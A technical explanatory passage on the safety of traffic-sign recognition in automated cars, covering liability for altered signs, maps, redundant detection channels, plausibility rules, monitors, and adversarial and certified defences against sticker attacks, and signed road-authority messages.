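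Road authorities would have difficulty finding such alterations. A sign that people can still read would pass their night inspections, and a picture on a private wall or the back of a van isn't among the signs they maintain. Responsibility is easier to assign in a factory, because the employer controls both the signs and the robots, but its staff would have the same difficulty noticing the change.

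Criminal law covers some of these cases. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere with traffic signs if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. A sticker that leaves the word STOP readable may not look dangerous, but the court also has to consider what the accused knew, so someone who chose the pattern because it fools cars would have a poor defence. A picture on a private wall is harder to prosecute under this section because it doesn't interfere with a traffic sign and may not be on or over a road. In every case, the police first have to discover the attack.

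A conviction wouldn't necessarily release the manufacturer from liability either. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim for a defective product. A court would still have to decide whether a car that misses a stickered sign is defective, and would probably be less sympathetic to the manufacturer if researchers had published the sticker pattern before the car went on sale.

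The manufacturer therefore seems the better choice to guard against alterations that people overlook, mainly because it has the information. If a whole fleet suddenly stops detecting a sign that is on its map, the manufacturer can send someone to look, though it still needs the road authority to clean or replace the sign. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor for attacks and report the results at least once a year to the approval authority or its technical service, but it does not require them to tell the road authority.

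## Design measures that limit the harm of a misread sign

Other parts of the design can catch a misread sign or make the error less dangerous. The 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on measures that engineers build in during development and on measures that work while the car is in use. Each measure depends on an assumption, and a safety case needs evidence that the assumption holds.

### Maps and fleet reports

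A car with a map of STOP signs can stop at a junction even if its camera misses the sign. Suppose the camera misses one sign in 1,000, the map lacks one permanent sign in 200, and these errors are unrelated. The car then misses about five permanent signs in a million. But the map contains no temporary signs, so the car misses one in 1,000 of them. If 1% of the STOP signs it meets are temporary, they account for two-thirds of all the signs it misses.

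The manufacturer can also compare detections with the map, as in the UL 4600 example, to calculate a miss rate for each type of permanent sign. Someone first has to check the recorded images to see whether the camera or the map was wrong. The comparison does not measure how often the system misses signs that were never on the map.

Reports from the fleet can keep the map up to date. Suppose 200 cars a day pass a junction, and one morning they all stop detecting its STOP sign. Someone may have removed the sign, or put a sticker on it that every car misreads. Software that automatically deletes missing signs from the map would delete the entry that was protecting the cars. Requiring a person or the road authority to confirm each deletion is safer. Additions need a check too, because a deceptive poster could add a false STOP sign to the map of every car in the fleet.

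### Two channels with a shared cause

A second camera, sensor or model gives the car another chance to find the sign. Engineers use the word "channel" for each independent route from the scene to a detection. In the earlier example, two recognisers each missed one sign in 1,000, and both would miss the same sign only once in a million if their errors were unrelated.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both channels. Call this share β and the miss rate p:

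joint miss rate = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009

The result is roughly 5 in 100,000, about fifty times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

The assumption of independence matters most when engineers use redundancy to justify testing each channel less or, as in ASIL decomposition, assigning it a lower safety integrity level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) allows separate test targets for each channel only if an analysis shows that the channels share no failure modes, or if the statistics account for the dependence. It compares a binomial model, which treats sensor errors as independent, with a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence.

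A manufacturer can estimate β, the fraction of one channel's misses that the other channel also misses, by checking the signs that the first channel missed. If the other channel caught all of 60 such signs, β is below about 5% with 95% confidence. At one miss per 1,000 signs, collecting 60 misses takes about 60,000 signs.

Measured dependence between networks' errors can be much higher than 5%. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three differently designed networks on the same set of German sign images. On about 6,300 test images, the networks misread 5.8%, 2.6% and 1.9%. If their errors were independent, at least two networks would be wrong on about 0.3% of the images, so a majority vote should fail no more often than that. The vote failed on 2.1%, slightly worse than the best network alone. Combining the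 networks' scores, with more weight given to networks that made fewer dangerous errors, reduced the failure rate to 1.6%.

The three networks were trained on the same images, so a type of sign that was rare for one was rare for all of them. They also failed together when Gao and colleagues used a strong digital attack that slightly changes the pixels. Each network's accuracy fell to between 47% and 57%, and their majority vote was right only 62% of the time.

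Programmers faced this problem long before neural networks. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a vote among the outputs decides the result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how teams with similar training tend to misinterpret an ambiguous specification in the same way. It also cites later work that found useful gains even without independence. A second channel can therefore be worth having, as long as nobody claims the one-in-a-million figure for it.

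The gain from adding a second detection channel depends on how it differs from the first. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested detectors in a driving simulator. A single detector's errors amounted to 19% of the objects in an average image. When the same detector also ran on a second camera 30 cm away, both views were wrong for 15.5%. Adding a differently designed detector on the original camera instead reduced the shared errors to 9.6%, while pairing detectors from the same family reduced them only to about 15%. If the two channels' errors had been independent, each at the original rate, both would have been wrong for about 4%. These were ordinary objects in a simulation, so the percentages don't apply to real signs, but the ranking probably does.

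A second camera is a particularly weak safeguard against an altered sign. Both cameras record the same sticker at almost the same angle, and if both images go to the same network, it will usually make the same mistake on each. The second camera does help when the first has a dirty lens or a broken cable.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that using sensors that work on different principles can reduce the common causes of performance insufficiencies but not eliminate them. Different sensors can also fail together for reasons outside the scene. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software can delay or freeze data before the car combines the sensors' outputs, and a calibration fault can shift positions while every sensor still appears healthy.

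*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. By that test, adding an accurate map helps a vehicle read a STOP sign more than adding a lidar does.

### Plausibility rules

A plausibility rule rejects a reading that doesn't fit the surroundings. If the camera reads a 130 km/h limit in a town, the car can keep the previous limit while it checks the reading. Such a rule would have stopped the Tesla in McAfee's test from accepting a 35 mph sign as 85 mph, provided the car had data on the type of road.

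A rule that rejects speed limits implausible for the road type on the map is ordinary code, so engineers can review and test it by the methods of ISO 26262 and state in the safety case exactly which errors it blocks. It doesn't block a plausible error, such as reading 30 as 50 in a town, and it can reject a correct reading if the map has the wrong road type. Driving too slowly is usually less harmful than driving too fast, so a manufacturer might accept a lower limit at once and require more evidence for a higher one. An absurdly low limit on a motorway also needs a check.

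A plausibility rule about which signs to expect can also help when the car misses one. If the car approaches a junction from a minor road and detects neither a STOP sign nor a sign giving it priority, it can slow down and prepare to give way. This works regardless of why the sign is missing, but the car must recognise the junction.

### Slower driving and a smaller operating domain

A slower car can stop for a sign that it detects late, like the partly hidden one in the earlier example. If it misses the sign and crashes, it does less damage, since a car at 50 km/h has about 40% of the kinetic energy it would have at 80 km/h. Track tests and basic physics can establish both benefits for the safety case.

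Slowing down as a safety measure assumes that the car knows when to do so, and this assumption can fail. The car gets no warning when it misses a sign, so something else has to trigger the slowdown, such as heavy rain, a dirty lens, a junction on the map or a sudden disagreement between sensors. A slow car can also be a hazard on a fast road.

In cars with the sign memory that Wang and colleagues found, lower speed also makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign but easier to make the car detect a false one.

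Limits on the operating domain remove some difficult situations. A company could exclude fog above a tested density, or every junction where it hasn't surveyed the signs. It can also derive limits from geometry. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites work that calculated how far and at what angle a car must see when it joins a freeway. If a car can see far enough straight ahead but not towards a side road that meets its own at a sharp angle, the company could exclude such junctions.

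The evidence here consists of a description of the domain and test results from inside it. The weak assumption is that the car will detect when it leaves the domain. It can check its position against a boundary fairly easily, but it may have trouble measuring fog. No boundary excludes stickers, since anyone can put one on a sign inside the domain.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A run-time monitor checks the system while the car is driving. One kind looks for inputs that differ from the training data. In a common design, the software takes the numbers from one of the network's inner layers, measures how far they are from the numbers the training images produced, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. The car can then slow down or rely on the map.

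*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes single unfamiliar inputs from shifts in the data as a whole, such as the data drift that ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes. A shift can be a reason to retrain the network and the monitor, and to revise the safety case and the operating domain. Alarm records can therefore show whether the evidence gathered before the car's launch still applies.

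A car can read an unusual image correctly, and when altered signs are rare, most of the monitor's alarms will be false. Suppose someone has altered one sign in 10,000. If the monitor catches 90% of altered signs and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, then among a million signs it raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Braking hard at every alarm would be dangerous, so the car's response has to be mild.

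A monitor also cannot catch a missed sign if it examines only the boxes that the detector finds. And an attacker can make an alteration look familiar. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found that natural-looking patches get past many defences because their statistics differ from those of the patches the defences were trained to detect.

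### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within a set of allowed changes, Δ:

minimise (1/n) × Σ max over δ in Δ of loss( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ )

For each image xᵢ, the software searches a set of allowed changes, Δ, for the change δ that increases the error most. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that error, and repeats both steps many times. For stickers, Δ might contain any pattern on one small part of the sign.

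The resulting evidence is a measured accuracy under specified attacks, which supports a claim about similar attacks. However, the search may have missed a worse change, and a real attacker could make changes outside Δ. Adversarial training also takes longer than ordinary training and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences for person detectors against 13 attack methods. One defence, Adyolo, alternates between improving its patches and improving its detector, and its performance depended heavily on which patches it was trained on. After retraining on a larger collection of patches, it reached an average precision of 71 to 79 out of 100 against five kinds in the collection, but only 22 and 38 against two kinds outside it.

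Many of the other defences look for a patch in the image and remove it. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers who know how a defence works can often get around it. PAD held up well against such attackers but took about 30 seconds to process each image. A car at 80 km/h travels almost 700 metres in that time. PAD also tended to mistake people for patches in tests with printed patches.

### Certified defences

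A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a given size can change the result for a particular image. The proof would be valuable evidence for a safety case, since it holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied a defence called PatchCleanser to cropped images of German signs. The software covers part of the image with a black square, uses the network to classify the sign, and repeats this for 36 overlapping positions. At least one of the squares completely covers any patch of the permitted size, so at least one classification comes from an image without the patch. If the classifications differ, the software adds a second square in every position to find which classification is stable.

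A test image is certified only if the network labels it correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two squares. This is difficult for signs, because a square over the middle can hide the digits of a speed limit. A normally trained ResNet-50 met the condition for only 4.8% of the images. Saxena and colleagues raised this to 60.0% by training the network on signs with the squares already in place.

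The proof applies to a single square patch covering 2.4% of the image, which is about 12 cm on a side for a 30-inch STOP sign that fills the picture. It doesn't cover the several stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on their STOP sign. It also doesn't show whether a detector finds the sign.

The defended network read 93.7% of clean signs correctly, compared with 99.2% for a normally trained one. On signs with digital patches, the figures were 85.7% and 76.6%. The defence therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of signs carry a patch. If every patch fooled the undefended network and the defence worked only on certified signs, the threshold would still be about 8%. A manufacturer would do better to run such a defence alongside the normal network and have the car slow down when the two disagree.

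Certified detection has the less demanding aim of raising an alarm when a patch has caused a wrong reading. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a method called HiCert. At its strictest setting, HiCert guaranteed an alarm for 96.6% of German signs, against 74.3% for earlier methods on the same network. But it also raises an alarm whenever the network is unsure about a partly masked sign. The published figures imply that HiCert would raise an alarm at this setting for about 59% of clean signs that the network reads correctly.

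In practice, a car also doesn't know whether someone has already altered the sign in front of it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can certify an image after an attacker has added a patch.

| Defence | Test images | Patch covered | Share with a guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser with mask-aware training | German signs | One square, 2.4% of the image | 60.0%, correct label | 99.2% accuracy on clean signs falls to 93.7%; up to 666 network runs per image |
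| HiCert, strictest setting | German signs | One square, 2% | 96.6%, alarm if the reading is wrong | False alarms on about 59% of correctly read signs (calculated) |
| HiCert, most lenient setting tested | German signs | One square, 2% | 80.7%, alarm if the reading is wrong | False alarms on about 29% (calculated) |
| MRCert | General photographs (ImageNet) | One square, 16 pixels wide | 35.1%, even after an attack | Runs with up to four masks at once |

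All of these methods work on images of a single object. For detectors, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, a certified defence against hiding attacks that lowers ordinary performance by only about 1%. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, ObjectSeeker scored 69 against a single patch on one detector, while the best uncertified defence scored 87. However, an attacker can't get around ObjectSeeker's guarantee by studying the defence. The guarantee holds only if the number and size of the patches are limited, and the computation needed rises steeply with the number of patches.

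### Signed messages from the road authority

A road authority that sends a sign's content by radio computes a digital signature from the message and a private key that only it holds. The car checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the message.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the key issued the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is correct or matches the metal sign. The message also needs to state where and when it is valid. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine 30 km/h message at a roadworks site and replay it beside a motorway.

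For the safety case, the signature rules out forged messages as long as the keys stay secret. A sticker on the sign does not affect the message, so the message and the camera have few causes of error in common. The message and the map may have more, because both could come from the same outdated record at the road authority.

Most of the cost is in deployment. Authorities need transmitters or a mobile data service, an accurate record of every sign, and a way to issue keys and cancel stolen ones, and cars need receivers. Until every sign in the operating domain has a message, a car can't treat a missing message as proof that there is no sign. Even then, a message may be missing because a transmitter has failed or someone is jamming the signal.

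Manufacturers also have to decide what the car does when the message and the sign disagree. The cautious response is usually to obey the stricter one and report the conflict.

| Conflict | Cautious response | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Message for a STOP sign, but the camera finds none | Stop | The authority has removed the sign but not the message |
| Camera finds a STOP sign, but there is no message | Stop if the place is plausible | Someone has put up a deceptive picture |
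| Message gives 50 km/h, sign gives 80 | Drive at 50 | The message is left over from finished roadworks |
| Message gives 80 km/h, sign gives 50 | Drive at 50 | Somebody has altered the sign |

European speed-assistance systems have less freedom, because of the rule that a numerical sign takes precedence.

### Missed signs against false braking

Almost every measure that detects more signs also makes the car brake more often for signs that aren't there, which is itself a hazard.

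To illustrate the choice, suppose each channel in the two-channel example also reports a STOP sign at 100 of every million places without one, and 5% of these errors share a cause.

| Rule | Missed signs per million signs | False stops per million places without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stop if either channel reports a sign | 51 | 195 |
| Stop only if both report one | 1,949 | 5 |

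If a car passes ten STOP signs an hour and 100 places where a false detection could occur, stopping when either channel detects a sign adds about one false stop for every missed sign it prevents. This is worthwhile at a junction on a country road, since running a STOP sign is usually far more dangerous than stopping unnecessarily. On a motorway, where there are no STOP signs to miss, it only adds false stops. The rule should therefore depend on location, requiring confirmation where a STOP sign would be implausible.

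If the car stops when either channel detects a sign, an attacker must fool both channels to hide a sign but only one to fake one.

Nagao and Machida found that, with four detectors, accepting an object if at least half of them reported it gave an average precision of 0.61, compared with 0.59 for accepting any single report and 0.49 for requiring all four.

Gentle braking also makes it easier to decide how to respond to an uncertain detection. Suppose a car at 80 km/h gets a weak detection of a STOP sign 120 metres ahead. If it waits two seconds for better evidence and then brakes at 3 m/s², it needs about 127 metres and stops beyond the line. If it brakes at 1 m/s² during those two seconds and then at 3 m/s², it needs only about 111 metres. If the sign turns out to be a poster, the car has lost about 7 km/h, and the driver behind has had plenty of time to react.
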